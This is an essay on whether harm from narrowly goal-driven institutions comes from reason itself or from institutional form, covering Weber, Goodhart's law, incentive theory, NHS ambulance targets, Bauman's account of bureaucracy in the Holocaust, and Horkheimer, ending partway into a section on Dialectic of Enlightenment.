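# Narrow Rationality in Institutions: Whether the Danger Lies in Reason or in Institutional Form

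## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Bureaucracies, markets and formal procedures can harm people by pursuing a narrow goal efficiently. This is puzzling because the harm seems to occur even when no one involved is foolish or malicious. Sociologists, economists and philosophers have written about the problem for more than a century, and much of their vocabulary goes back to Max Weber, the German sociologist who studied bureaucracy and capitalism before 1920.

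Suppose a clerk in a benefits office closes any file that still lacks a document after thirty days, because the rule requires it and most such claimants have lost interest. Her supervisor counts closed files because the ministry asks for that count, and an official at the ministry ranks offices by it because there is no better measure. A claimant whose hospital took six weeks to send a letter goes through the winter without money. All three officials could defend what they did. Markets produce similar cases without any ministry. Each fishing crew takes a few more fish because its rivals would catch whatever it left, and eventually no fish remain.

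Some writers blame reason itself, because the habit of calculating leads people to treat everything, including one another, as material for use. Others blame institutional form, the rules that fix a goal and leave nobody free to revise it. A third group blames undirected competition, in which each participant must keep up with the rest or fail. Defenders of calculation reply that the trouble is usually too little reasoning, as when people rely on poor evidence, draw careless inferences or don't check a plan. The answer affects the remedy, because recruiting cleverer officials will do little to fix a faulty institutional form, and officials who reason badly may continue to do so under new rules.

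### Reasoning about means

*Practical Reason* (Wallace and Kiesewetter 2024) reports a common account of reasoning as a process of inference in which a person starts from some attitudes, such as beliefs and intentions, and forms or changes others. Reasoning is theoretical when it settles what to believe and practical when it settles what to do. The clerk does both when she infers from past files that a silent claimant has probably given up and then decides to close the case.

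Instrumental rationality covers only part of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), a person has it insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends. Way's *Instrumental Rationality*, an entry for a different encyclopedia, gives the example of someone who has decided to give up smoking. It would be rational for her to stop buying cigarettes, and irrational to take no steps at all. The definition does not require the end to be a good one. The Stanford entry illustrates this with a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows that a certain button will do it. His intention to press the button fits with everything else he wants and believes. Whether he has any reason to press it is a separate question, and philosophers since David Hume have disputed whether reason can judge ends at all.

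Suppose a person intends an end and sees that it requires a certain means, but is unwilling to take that means. She is now incoherent. On a reading that Wallace and Kiesewetter describe as widely discussed, the instrumental principle requires only that she restore coherence, either by taking the means or by giving up the end. A private person can usually do either, but an official often can't give up the end. The clerk may come to think that the thirty-day target is a bad one, since she can meet it only by cutting off people who need the money, but she has no authority to drop it, so she must comply, resign or break the rule.

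### Institutions and their form

An institution puts her in that position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* describes an organised institution, such as a hospital, court or government, as a structure of roles. Tasks define each role, and rules govern how people perform them. The roles depend on one another and often form a hierarchy, so that some people decide what others must do. This description fits the ministry better than the fishing grounds. *Institutions, Rules and Equilibria* gives a broader definition, treating institutions as "rules-in-equilibrium". An equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can gain by changing only their own conduct. On this definition, institutions include markets, because an institution needs nobody in charge, only rules that people follow because doing so is their best option given what everyone else does.

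Institutional form means the rules, measures, roles and incentives that determine what people in an institution may decide and what they are rewarded for. It excludes the particular people who hold the posts and most of what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls institutional culture, the unwritten attitudes, such as secrecy or loyalty to colleagues, that can pervade an office. Form is close to a concern of Weber's, who distinguished the formal rationality of decisions based on calculation and general rules from the substantive rationality of results that serve some ultimate value.

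To say that a ministry "pursues" a goal is shorthand. Kalberg (1980), in *Max Weber's Types of Rationality*, stresses that for Weber only individuals act, and that corporations and states exist as a consequence of what individuals do. Philosophers still argue over whether institutions can be agents in their own right, but this report's question does not depend on the answer, because even if only people act, it remains to be explained how so many actions that are defensible on their own add up to a result that is not.

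### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Much of the explanation depends on proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what people really want, such as closed files for claims properly handled or exam marks for education. Institutions use proxies because what they want is often hard to observe, and a good proxy can guide decisions well. Problems begin when people try to maximize the proxy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a study of catastrophic risk, states this formally. Let M be the proxy and V the true goal. Even if M and V are positively correlated in past data, the policy with the highest expected M may not have the highest expected V, because the data record how the two moved together before anyone was trying to raise M.

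Economists know a version of this as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who recalls its origin in *Whither Now?* (1997). When he worked at the Bank of England, the Bank asked him to find out whether the amount of money people hold bears a predictable relation to incomes and interest rates. His results, published in 1970, suggested that it did. Partly because of them, the Bank gave up its direct limits on bank lending in 1971 and relied on interest rates instead. In 1972 and 1973 broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster than the estimated relation implied, though the relation for narrow money held. Goodhart noticed that in most developed countries the relation that broke down worst was almost always the one for whichever definition of money the central bank preferred as an indicator. At a conference in Australia in 1975 he turned this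 into what he calls a "jocular footnote", to the effect that a statistical regularity will collapse once a government relies on it for control.

The law's popular wording is broader: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry from a research-training network, credits this wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Her *'Improving ratings'* (1997) dealt with the official auditing of British universities.

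A constructed example shows the mechanism. An agency has 10 hours of staff time to divide between measured work, m, and unmeasured work, n. The measured work might be inspections, which head office can count, and the unmeasured work the follow-up visits that make inspections worth doing, which it cannot. Each is useless without the other, so let the true value of the agency's work be the square root of m times n:

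V = √(m × n), with m + n = 10.

| Measured hours, m | Unmeasured hours, n | True value, V |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose at first nobody is rewarded for m, and experienced staff split their time evenly because that is what works. An agency with 8 hours then does 4 hours of measured work and has a value of 4, while one with 12 hours does 6 and has a value of 6. Across agencies the measure tracks the true value exactly, so an analyst who recommended m as a proxy would have excellent evidence.

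Now head office rewards only m. Staff shift their time towards it, and the agency goes from 5 hours on each kind of work to 9 on measured work and 1 on the other. Measured work rises by 80 per cent, but true value falls from 5 to 3. If staff move the last hour too, the agency gets the highest possible score, 10, and its true value falls to 0.

A dull rule-follower looks at the bonus each month, moves another hour to whatever earned it, and reaches 10 and 0 after some months. A clever planner writes down the problem (make m as large as possible when m and n sum to 10), solves it in a moment, and reaches 10 and 0 by the afternoon. She may even see that the result is worthless. But if both must pursue the target and neither may change it, they reach the same split, and her intelligence only gets her there sooner.

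The example also shows why Goodhart's law is a warning rather than a strict law. An agency that started at 2 and 8, neglecting its inspections, would at first do better under the same reward, with its value rising from 4 to 5 before it began to fall. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* states that not every proxy becomes harmful, and that stronger optimisation does not always lower the true result. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study how the outcome depends on the gap between measure and goal, especially on whether that gap has "heavy tails", meaning that very large gaps are fairly common. They construct a case in which the goal has light tails, the gap has heavy ones, and pushing the measure too far does damage. Intuitively, when huge errors are common enough, the highest scores come mostly from errors.

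Economists had worked out the incentive side of the problem much earlier. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. In the main version of the model, the worker's burden depends on his total effort, so higher pay for one task always draws some attention away from the rest. They show that the best contract may then be a fixed wage with no bonus, even where good measures of output exist. More generally, the case for rewarding one activity weakens as the activities competing for the same hours become harder to measure. Their main example is the proposal to pay teachers by test scores, which critics expected to crowd out curiosity, creative thinking, and practice in speaking and writing.

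In the 10-hour agency, a fixed wage removes the reason to abandon the follow-up visits, provided that staff will work their hours without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom also derive another remedy, in which one employee does the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another does the rest. If each works 5 of the 10 hours, the value returns to 5, because a bonus for inspections can no longer draw time away from the visits. This works only where the tasks can be separated, and a teacher cannot easily leave encouraging curiosity to a colleague.

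### Three questions for telling the answers apart

To call narrow rationality a distinct danger is to claim that it differs from ordinary error and ordinary wrongdoing. Three questions test that claim in a given case:

1. Does the harm occur although each person reasons well about his own part?
2. Would a better reasoner in the same post, under the same rules, prevent it?
3. Would other rules, with the same people, prevent it?

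For the 10-hour agency, the three answers are yes, no and yes. Everyone responds sensibly to the reward, the clever planner does no better than the dull clerk, and a fixed wage or a division of jobs solves the problem with the same staff. This pattern points to institutional form. Undirected competition can produce the same three answers, but then nobody has the authority to write better rules. For example, the fishing crews would all gain from a catch limit, but no single crew can impose one.

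If the harm came from a mistake that a more careful person in the same post would have avoided, the case points to too little reasoning. It would point to reason itself if people reasoned well, better reasoners didn't help or made matters worse, and every change of rules failed because people calculated how to exploit each new one.

Both of these last two verdicts are hard to establish. It is hard to show that no rules would have helped, because someone can always propose another set. And after a disaster, we can nearly always describe a wiser person who would have seen it coming. That description counts as evidence only if the wiser person is limited to what the official could have known at the time and the powers the official actually had.

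Those powers are one reason why real cases can be mixed. Discretion is an official's authority to depart from a rule or target in a particular case, and the value of good reasoning depends on how much discretion the post allows. Suppose the agency's staff may use 4 of their 10 hours as they see fit, with no loss of bonus. The rule-follower still spends all 10 on inspections, out of habit, for a value of 0. The planner spends her 4 on follow-up visits and reaches about 4.9. A better reasoner now prevents most of the harm, but only because someone first changed the institution's form to allow this discretion.

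Goodhart's own episode is mixed as well. In 1972 and 1973, banks each defending their market share bid deposit rates so high that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking a loan and depositing it again. Goodhart attributes much of the breakdown to the new regime, which encouraged banks to compete in this way, and that is an explanation by form. His critics blamed lax monetary policy, and he concedes that policy was, in hindsight, far too weak, which sounds more like a failure of judgement. Politics also played a part, since late in 1973 the government demanded slower monetary growth without any further rise in interest rates. The Bank then limited the growth of interest-bearing deposits, and broad money slowed quickly. The same bankers were now working under different rules, which again favours form. But the property boom was collapsing in the same months, so the new limit does not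 fully explain the slowdown.

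## Weber and his successors: rules that are rational in form whatever their results

Weber had terms for the 10-hour agency's problem well before economists named Goodhart's law. In *Economy and Society*, which he left unfinished when he died in 1920, he distinguished formal from substantive rationality, and he thought an institution could do very well on the first and badly on the second.

### Two ways for an economy to be rational

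The formal rationality of an economy is the extent to which people can and do base their decisions on quantitative calculation. Money raises it more than anything else. The sociologist Talcott Parsons explains why in his introduction to *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the 1947 English translation of the treatise's first part. A tonne of coal, a week's labour and a delivery contract can't be added together directly, but each has a price. A firm can therefore put them all into one account and guide its decisions by a single number, its profit or loss for the period.

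Substantive rationality is the degree to which economic activity adequately provides a given group of people with goods, judged by some ultimate value, which Weber left open. A socialist might judge an economy by equality, a defender of aristocracy by how well it keeps the ranks apart, and a general by how well it prepares the country for war. A substantively rational institution is therefore not necessarily humane, and anyone who calls an institution substantively irrational needs to state the value they are judging it by.

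Formal and substantive rationality can diverge because a price reflects what somebody will pay. A baker who keeps perfect accounts can learn from them how many loaves will sell at each price, but not who is hungry. If a hungry family has no money, the accounts won't include its need. Weber concluded that we can't tell who gets what from the formal rationality of money accounting alone, because we also need to know how income is distributed.

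Weber wrote that the requirements of formal and substantive rationality always conflict in principle, however often they coincide in practice. His readers tend to forget that he also thought the two had coincided to a relatively high degree in the decades before he wrote, if the standard is to keep the largest possible number of people at a minimum level of subsistence. "In principle" probably means that nothing in formal calculation ties it to any particular value, so its agreement with substantive rationality depends on circumstances.

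Weber's own example of the conflict is the control of labour. In capital accounting, a firm values all its assets in money at the start and end of a period and counts the difference as profit or loss. This works best when the owner can predict what labour will cost and produce. Suppose the weavers in a mill inherit their places and work at the customary pace. The owner can't choose the fastest weavers, move a man to another loom or dismiss anyone when orders fall, so he can only guess what next year's cloth will cost. Once he controls hiring and discipline, his accounts become far more exact. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* Weber surveys how owners came to hold the land, premises, tools and materials used in production, and notes that workers who lost these generally lost their say in management as well.

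Weber concluded that capital accounting reaches its highest formal rationality only where workers are subject to the owners' control, and he called this a substantive irrationality of the modern economy. That judgment depends on some value, such as the independence of workers, and a person who cared only about cheap cloth wouldn't agree with it.

Weber also did not conclude that society should abandon capital accounting. He argued that a fully planned economy would have to accept less exact calculation, because it would lack real market prices. It would also weaken the incentive to work, because it could not let a worker's family suffer the full consequences of his inefficiency. Any substantive gain from planning would therefore mean a loss of formal rationality. Parsons adds that as calculation spreads, it offends people's moral sentiments, and they respond by interfering with the market,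 which can undermine the conditions that made the calculation possible.

### Why the terms describe institutions and not minds

Weber uses the terms formal and substantive rationality to describe institutions, and instrumental and value rationality to describe what individuals do. In his chapter of *The Cambridge Companion to Weber*, edited by Turner (2000), the political theorist Jon Elster insists that readers must not confuse the two pairs. He warns against taking Weber's account of formal rationality as an indictment of people who calculate.

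| Term | What it describes | The question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Formal rationality | An institution | Do its decisions rest on calculation and general rules? |
| Substantive rationality | An institution | Do its results serve a stated ultimate value? |
| Instrumental rationality | A person's action | Has she chosen effective means to her ends? |
| Value rationality | A person's action | Does she act on a value whatever follows from it? |

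Parsons's gloss in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* clarifies the lower half of the table. A value-rational person serves one absolute value whatever she must sacrifice for it, while an instrumentally rational person has several ends and stops pursuing one when it would mean sacrificing too much of the others.

Formal rationality is different from instrumental rationality, and substantive rationality is different from value rationality. Elster points out that formal rationality in law and administration consists mainly in bringing cases under general rules, which is not means-end reasoning. A benefits clerk who closes a file on the thirtieth day, for example, need not ask what closing it will achieve. Substantive rationality differs from value rationality in how it treats consequences, since a substantively rational institution aims at them and a value-rational person disregards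 them.

Weber also held that formal rationality serves the interests of people with economic power. Elster accepts that this may be true but denies that the powerful must have created it for that purpose, or that it works by calculating their advantage. He compares it to drawing lots. A committee may adopt a coin toss because it settles a matter efficiently, but efficiency doesn't determine which side comes up. Similarly, a court that applies general rules may benefit property owners on the whole, although the judge in each case considers only the rule.

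Institutions still need staff who reason. A firm's agents must be able to choose means to its ends, and officials need some motive to do what their posts require. Elster finds two such motives in Weber's account: belief in duty, which is a form of value rationality, and career incentives, which appeal to instrumental rationality. An office could therefore be formally rational to the highest degree even if its staff obeyed purely out of conviction and never calculated anything for themselves.

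Kalberg focuses more on the individual. He holds that formal and substantive rationality, like the other types he finds in Weber, are regular patterns of action, and that these patterns are based in people's capacity for means-end and value-rational action. The two readings are compatible because an office can have a property that none of the people in it has.

This limits what Weber's work can prove. Harm done by a formally rational office is not in itself evidence against instrumental reasoning, because the staff may have done very little such reasoning. Anyone who uses Weber to blame reason itself must first show that the harm came from the way people calculated. Jürgen Habermas later reworked Weber's account of rationalisation with this difficulty in mind.

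### The official as part of a machine

*Classical Sociological Theory and Foundations of American Sociology* (Hurst, 2019) reprints Weber's description of bureaucracy, his best-known institution. The description is easiest to understand by comparison with what bureaucracy replaced. Feudal and ancient rulers sent out companions or court servants, whose vague authority ended with the errand. The modern official has a fixed area of competence, and rules limit the commands he may give and the force he may use. He belongs to a hierarchy in which higher offices supervise lower ones, and a citizen who dislikes a decision can appeal to the office above. He works from written files, has expert training, and holds the post as his main occupation. He keeps its money and equipment separate from his own.

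Above all, the official follows general rules. Weber notes that an authority empowered by law to regulate a matter may do so only in the abstract, not by a separate command for each case. This excludes the privileges and favours by which older rulers governed. Elsewhere in the treatise he describes the official's attitude as *sine ira et studio*, without anger or partiality. The official should treat a claimant as he would anyone else with the same papers.

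Weber thought that bureaucracy had spread because it was technically superior to every other form of administration, as a machine is superior to handwork. His description suggests that files let a successor take up a case where his predecessor left it, that fixed areas of responsibility stop two offices from giving contradictory orders, and that a salaried official has less need to live off fees and bribes. Impersonality also protects claimants who have no personal connections in the ministry. Weber connected it with the democratic demand for equality before the law, and later economic sociologists have linked this kind of civil service to economic growth.

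He made the same claim much less calmly in 1909, when he spoke to the Association for Social Policy, a German society of reform-minded economists. In the English text, *Max Weber on Bureaucratization in 1909* (1944), he says that no machinery works as precisely or as cheaply as the human machine of bureaucracy. If faultless administration were the only goal, he adds, one might as well do away with everything except the official hierarchy. He thought it a disaster that his audience treated this as almost the only goal. Modern enterprise already measured each person's performance, so that each became a little cog preoccupied only with becoming a bigger one. He feared a world full of such people, who needed order and grew helpless without it. He believed that nobody could stop the process, so he asked what people could set against the machine to save a part of mankind from "this parceling-out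 of the soul".

Weber hardly mentions the victims of bureaucracy in this complaint. He worried mainly about what bureaucracy does to officials and to the students who want to become officials, which is a different harm from the claimant's winter without money. He also doubted that well-behaved officials were enough to make a country succeed. He said that France, America and England had partly corrupt civil services and had done better in the world than Germany, whose civil service was highly moral. He was judging by national power, which shows how little his idea of substantive rationality had to do with kindness.

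Weber's best-known image, the "iron cage", comes from an earlier work, *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1904–05), and concerns the economy more than the civil service. He argued that the Puritans worked methodically because they believed God had called them to it. Their successors have to work the same way, with or without that belief, because a competitive economy ruins those who don't. The Puritan preacher Richard Baxter had wanted care for worldly goods to lie on the believer's shoulders like a light cloak. Weber wrote that the cloak had become a *stahlhartes Gehäuse*, a steel-hard casing. Parsons translated this as "iron cage", which loses the suggestion that the casing shapes the person inside it as well as holding him. Weber did not claim to know what would follow, and he allowed for new prophets or a revival of old ideals.

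### When devotion to rules defeats their purpose

Weber explained why general rules make an office reliable but said less about how they go wrong from day to day. The American sociologist Robert Merton supplied a mechanism in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), in four steps:

1. An effective bureaucracy needs its officials to respond reliably, so it demands strict devotion to the rules.
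2. Devotion turns the rules into absolutes, and officials no longer see them as means to a purpose.
3. Officials who treat rules as absolute adapt badly to cases that the authors of the rules did not foresee.
4. The qualities that make the office efficient in general therefore make it inefficient in particular cases.

Merton called the second step displacement of goals, and explained it by comparison with bridge building. An engineer makes a bridge's supports stronger than the expected load requires, to be safe. Likewise, a bureaucracy instils more devotion than the work needs, because too little would be dangerous, and the surplus devotion goes to the details of procedure.

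His example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew the American explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen applied for American citizenship, which required five years' continuous residence. The naturalisation bureau held that he had interrupted his residence by going to Antarctica, although he had gone on an American ship, as a member of an American expedition, to a base called Little America. The bureau could not treat the base as American soil, because that would have meant deciding a question of international law, which was outside its competence. Each step of the reasoning is correct. But the residence rule presumably exists to test an applicant's attachment to the country, and the bureau applied it against a man who had given better evidence of attachment than most applicants could.

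Merton offered the mechanism as a hypothesis, and part of it is doubtful. He thought officials overdo the rules mainly because they have learned to revere them. Peter Blau observed two American government agencies in the late 1940s and reached a different view in *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* (1955). The officials who clung to procedure tended to be insecure and afraid of what a superior might say, while those who felt secure in their jobs adapted the rules readily. If Blau is right, step two depends less on reverence than on what happens to an official who departs from a rule and turns out to be wrong. An institution can change those consequences without asking officials to revere the rules less.

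### The eight-minute ambulance

A large case from England lets us compare the two explanations. In *What's measured is what matters* (2006), Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood studied the targets the government set for the National Health Service in the early 2000s. One required ambulances to arrive within 8 minutes for 75 per cent of calls that might be immediately life-threatening. This standard had existed since 1996, and many services missed it for several years with little consequence.

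From 2001 the government published an annual rating of zero to three stars for each trust, the local public body that runs a hospital or an ambulance service. A few key targets largely decided the rating. Managers of trusts with no stars faced public humiliation and might lose their jobs, while trusts with three stars got more freedom from central control. Bevan and Hood call the system "targets and terror". When the 8-minute standard became a key target for ambulance trusts, reported performance jumped. Some trusts had been reaching only about 40 per cent of these calls in time, and after a year even the worst reported nearly 70 per cent.

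Inspectors then looked at the recorded times and found evidence that about a third of trusts had "corrected" them to under 8 minutes. If times are recorded accurately, the number of responses should decline fairly smoothly as the minutes pass, since nothing about traffic or distance changes at exactly 8 minutes. Some trusts had a spike just inside the limit and very few calls just beyond it. The definition of an urgent call was also loose. Some trusts put fewer than 10 per cent of their emergency calls in the life-threatening category and others more than 50 per cent, so trusts that reached the same percentage of these calls within 8 minutes could be providing quite different services.

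Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody can say how much of the improvement was real, because the government never set up a systematic audit of the data. Shaving a few seconds off calls that narrowly missed the limit seems unlikely to explain a rise from 40 to 70 per cent, although looser classification could explain more of it. Bevan and Richard Hamblin (2009) later compared the four countries of the United Kingdom, which shared the 75 per cent target. England, the only one to tie the target to star ratings, met it, while the others missed it by wide margins. The comparison suggests that the threat changed how ambulance services worked, and that a target without consequences did little.

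The measure had plainly become an end for some trusts, as Merton would expect. His second step fits less well, because a manager who turns 8 minutes 20 seconds into 7 minutes 59 has worked out what the rule rewards and has no reverence for it. He behaves more like the staff in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, who shift their effort towards whatever brings the bonus. Goal displacement can thus occur among officials who don't believe in the rule at all, as well as among those who believe in it too much.

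The threshold itself caused some of the harm. Under this target, an ambulance that arrives after 9 minutes counts the same as one that arrives after 40, so once a crew has missed the limit, the trust gains nothing by hurrying. Two changes of form would help: rewarding a lower average time would remove that fault, and random checks of the records would make altering them riskier. But about two-thirds of the trusts showed no sign of having altered their times, although they worked under the same threat, so their managers evidently had some freedom to report honestly.

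### Bureaucracy and mass murder

In *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989), the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman linked bureaucracy to something far graver than late ambulances and lost citizenship papers. He argued that modern bureaucracy was a necessary but not sufficient condition for the murder of Europe's Jews, which he did not see as a relapse into barbarism. Antisemitism was ancient, and riots had killed Jews for centuries. But to kill millions of people across a continent, he thought, a state needed offices, timetables and staff who would do their part without hatred or much thought about the whole.

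On his account, two features of bureaucracy made this possible. The first is the division of labour. An official far down the chain does a task that looks the same whatever its final purpose, so he need not connect it with a death. Bauman's example is the railway manager, for whom the load consists of tonnes and kilometres. The historian Raul Hilberg documented that the German railways did handle the deportations as routine work. They charged the SS, the Nazi force that organised the deportations, the third-class passenger fare for the people it sent to the camps, with half price for children under ten and a group discount for transports of at least 400.

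Second, technical responsibility replaces moral responsibility. The official asks whether he has done the job correctly, on time and within budget, and leaves its purpose to his superiors. Bauman traced this attitude to Weber. In *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), Weber wrote that an official who thinks an order wrong should object, but that if his superior insists, honour requires him to carry it out as conscientiously as if he agreed with it.

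Bauman also drew on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. When the victim sat in another room and could only pound on the wall, 65 per cent of volunteers gave the maximum shock. When they had to press his hand onto the shock plate, 30 per cent did. When the volunteer performed only a subsidiary task while somebody else gave the shocks, 37 out of 40 stayed to the end. These results support the claim that distance and divided tasks make cruelty easier. But they come from sessions of about an hour with a scientist in the room, so they are weaker evidence about men who organised killing for years.

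Paul du Gay's *In Praise of Bureaucracy* (2000) is the strongest reply to Bauman on behalf of bureaucracy. Du Gay argues that Bauman mistakes the ethic of office for an absence of ethics. A good official puts aside his private enthusiasms, treats people equally under the rules and serves the office rather than a person. He has to learn to do this, and du Gay regards it as a moral achievement. The Nazi state attacked this ethic. In April 1933 the government passed a law to dismiss civil servants who were Jewish or considered politically unreliable, and from August 1934 it made the rest swear a personal oath to Adolf Hitler. Party organisations overrode ministries and competed with them for the same tasks. In Weber's terms, fixed competences and impersonal rules were giving way to an older form of rule, in which the ruler assigns tasks to trusted companions.

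Ian Kershaw's research on how the Nazi regime made decisions supports du Gay. Kershaw found that officials and party men often acted without precise orders, guessing what Hitler would want and trying to outdo one another in providing it. Kershaw called this "working towards the Führer", a phrase from a Nazi official's 1934 speech. People who work this way use discretion freely, which is nearly the opposite of devotion to rules.

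Still, du Gay's defence covers only part of the German state, because much of the ordinary civil service kept its routines. A decree of November 1941 took citizenship and property from German Jews living abroad, including those whom the police had deported across the border. Tax offices then listed their furniture, auctioned it and issued receipts. The officials who did this broke no rule of procedure. The ethic of office tells an official to apply the law impartially and to object to a bad order through the proper channels. If the law itself orders the robbery of a particular group and the superior insists, Weber's account of official honour gives the official no clear ground for refusing. He could resign, but another official would then carry out the order.

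Historians who stress ideology dispute Bauman's picture on other grounds. In *An Uncompromising Generation* (2002), Michael Wildt studied the leaders of the Reich Security Main Office, the headquarters of the SS and police apparatus. Most were young and well educated, and many had been committed to radical nationalism since their student days. They designed their institution to serve that commitment, and they moved between desk jobs in Berlin and commanding shooting units in the East. In *Hitler's Bureaucrats* (2002), Yaacov Lozowick similarly concluded that the men in Adolf Eichmann's department knew the purpose of their work and believed in it.

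Much of the killing also involved no distance between killers and victims. Germans and their local helpers shot between one and a half and two million Jews, usually at close range. Christopher Browning, who gives more weight to conformity than to ideology, described one of the units that did this in *Ordinary Men* (1992). Before its first massacre, in the Polish village of Józefów in July 1942, the commander told some 500 policemen that the older men among them could decline to take part. About a dozen stepped forward, and no division of labour hid the victims from the rest.

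On this evidence, Bauman's two mechanisms can still explain how so many clerks, railwaymen and tax officials could take part, and how the state could reach victims across a continent. But the evidence doesn't support the idea that the goal grew out of bureaucratic routine. Convinced people set the goal, and they used bureaucratic rules when the rules were useful and broke them when they got in the way. Many of the leaders pursued one absolute end with little regard for the consequences, even for the German war effort. In Elster's terms, they were value-rational in a terrible cause, so a theory that blames only the calculation of means doesn't account for them.

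### How Weber would answer the three questions

Weber would say that harm can easily occur even when each person reasons well about his own part. Formal rationality does not guarantee any particular result, so a bookkeeper may make no mistakes in an economy that leaves people hungry.

Weber indicated in the 1909 speech that a better reasoner in the same post would not prevent the harm. His colleagues expected public officials to treat miners better than private owners did, but Weber said that conditions in state-owned mines were notoriously the worst of all, and that nobody was to blame. An official who quarrelled with the workers every day and saw them interfere with his carefully made plans would come to wish them all to the devil. Weber said that he would do no better himself. Intelligence might even make things worse, because such officials would rightly think themselves cleverer than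 the miners and conclude that they knew what was good for the miners.

Weber thought that an official should carry out policy, but that a political leader must answer personally for the choice of ends. He blamed many of Germany's misfortunes on officials who had held leaders' positions. In *Parliament and Government in a Reconstructed Germany* (1918), he called for a parliament with the power to question officials under oath and inspect their files, so that they could not hide behind expert knowledge that nobody else had. He also expected the work of parliamentary committees to train politicians who could use that power.

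That proposal is most of his answer to the third question, whether other rules would help with the same people. He thought some would, and he spent the last years of his life arguing for them, but he did not believe that any set of rules could remove the conflict between formal and substantive rationality. If the state replaced the mine owner, the miners would face an employer with the same point of view and more power. Giving workers secure rights to their jobs would reduce the firm's ability to calculate. Weber therefore comes closest to those who locate the danger in institutional form, though every form he could think of had its own substantive drawbacks.

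## The view that reason itself is the danger, and Habermas's reply

Weber held that people can learn from science what they must give up to act on their values, but not which values to hold. If he was right, reasoning can show that an institution pursues its goal badly but never that it has the wrong goal. Some German philosophers of the next generation saw this limit on reason as the real disaster. In their view, the bookkeeper and the benefits clerk are doing what modern people have learned to call thinking, and the fault lies in that kind of thinking.

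### Whether reason can judge ends

The dispute is older than Weber. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume argued that reasoning alone can't give anyone an end. He recognised two kinds of reasoning: comparing ideas, as in arithmetic, and inferring causes and effects from experience. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay what he owes, and without that desire the total would not move him to act. Knowledge of causes matters to him only if he cares about the effects. Hume therefore called reason the slave of the passions. By "passions" he meant all desires and feelings, including calm ones such as benevolence.

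On this view, a passion is unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief or leads someone to choose means that won't work. Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. He was not defending that preference. He thought people condemn such things because of sympathy and other moral feelings, which no proof could replace.

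Immanuel Kant replied in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that some commands bind people regardless of what they want. Suppose a man needs money and considers promising to repay a loan, though he knows he can't. Kant tells him to ask whether everyone in need could act on the same principle. If they did, nobody would believe such promises and his own would get him nothing, so his plan works only if other people don't do the same. It also uses the lender merely as a means, which Kant thought reason forbids.

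In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant added a case in which a ruler threatens to hang a man unless he gives false evidence against an honest person. The man may not know whether he would refuse, but he knows he could, because he knows he ought to. Kant took this as evidence that reason can bind the will even against the love of life. A follower of Hume would say that a man who refuses is moved by some other passion, such as pity or shame.

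Philosophers still disagree about this, and the answer matters to the clerk with the thirty-day target. If Kant is right, she can tell the ministry that it is making a mistake, whereas on Hume's view her objection expresses a concern that the ministry may not share.

### Horkheimer on objective and subjective reason

Max Horkheimer directed the Institute for Social Research, the home of the Frankfurt School, and took it into exile when the Nazis came to power. He believed that something like Hume's view of reason had prevailed. In *Eclipse of Reason*, Horkheimer (1947) calls this subjective reason, which consists in classifying, inferring and fitting means to purposes that people more or less take for granted. When people who reason this way do examine a purpose, they ask only whether it serves their own or their community's survival or advantage.

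Horkheimer argues that for much of Western history, philosophers such as Plato, Aristotle and the German idealists believed instead in objective reason, a rational order in the world itself against which a person could measure her aims. Plato tried to prove in the *Republic* that someone who lives by this order also lives happily. These philosophers considered working out the means to an end a part of reason, but only a small part.

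Horkheimer argued that critical thinking first discredited superstition, then discredited the idea of a rational order as one more superstition. People still wanted justice, equality and tolerance, but these ideals had lost what he calls their intellectual roots. He counted Weber among those responsible. Horkheimer thought that even Weber's substantive rationality was only another way of fitting means to ends, because Weber left the choice of ultimate values outside reason.

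Horkheimer saw the political danger in cases where tyranny is profitable. If powerful firms would profit from a dictatorship and had a good chance of setting one up, then by the standard of subjective reason they would be foolish not to try. Only a threat to their own interests could give them a reason to stop. In *End of Reason*, an essay from the war years, Horkheimer observed that this kind of reason is as indispensable in modern warfare as in business. He also thought that it eventually fails on its own terms, and compared it to a razor blade sharpened so often that it is too thin even for the jobs that remain to it.

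Horkheimer's argument is weakest where it suggests that belief in objective reason protects anyone. Aristotle believed in a rational order and concluded from it that some people are slaves by nature. Horkheimer concedes that reason has never really directed society. He did not want to revive the old systems, and at the end of the book he asks that each kind of reason criticise the other. His complaint is therefore the narrower one that people who can reason only about means have lost a way of objecting. A Humean can answer that they still have sympathy and anger, and that these have moved more people to resist tyrants than Plato's arguments have.

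### From the fear of nature to the control of people

In 1942, in Los Angeles, Horkheimer and his colleague Theodor Adorno began a more radical book, *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (Horkheimer and Adorno, 2002, in the modern English edition). They set out to explain why humanity was sinking into a new barbarism when it had the means to live decently. They used "enlightenment" to mean the whole advance of thought, from the first myths to modern science. The opening chapter, *The Concept of Enlightenment*, contains the main argument.

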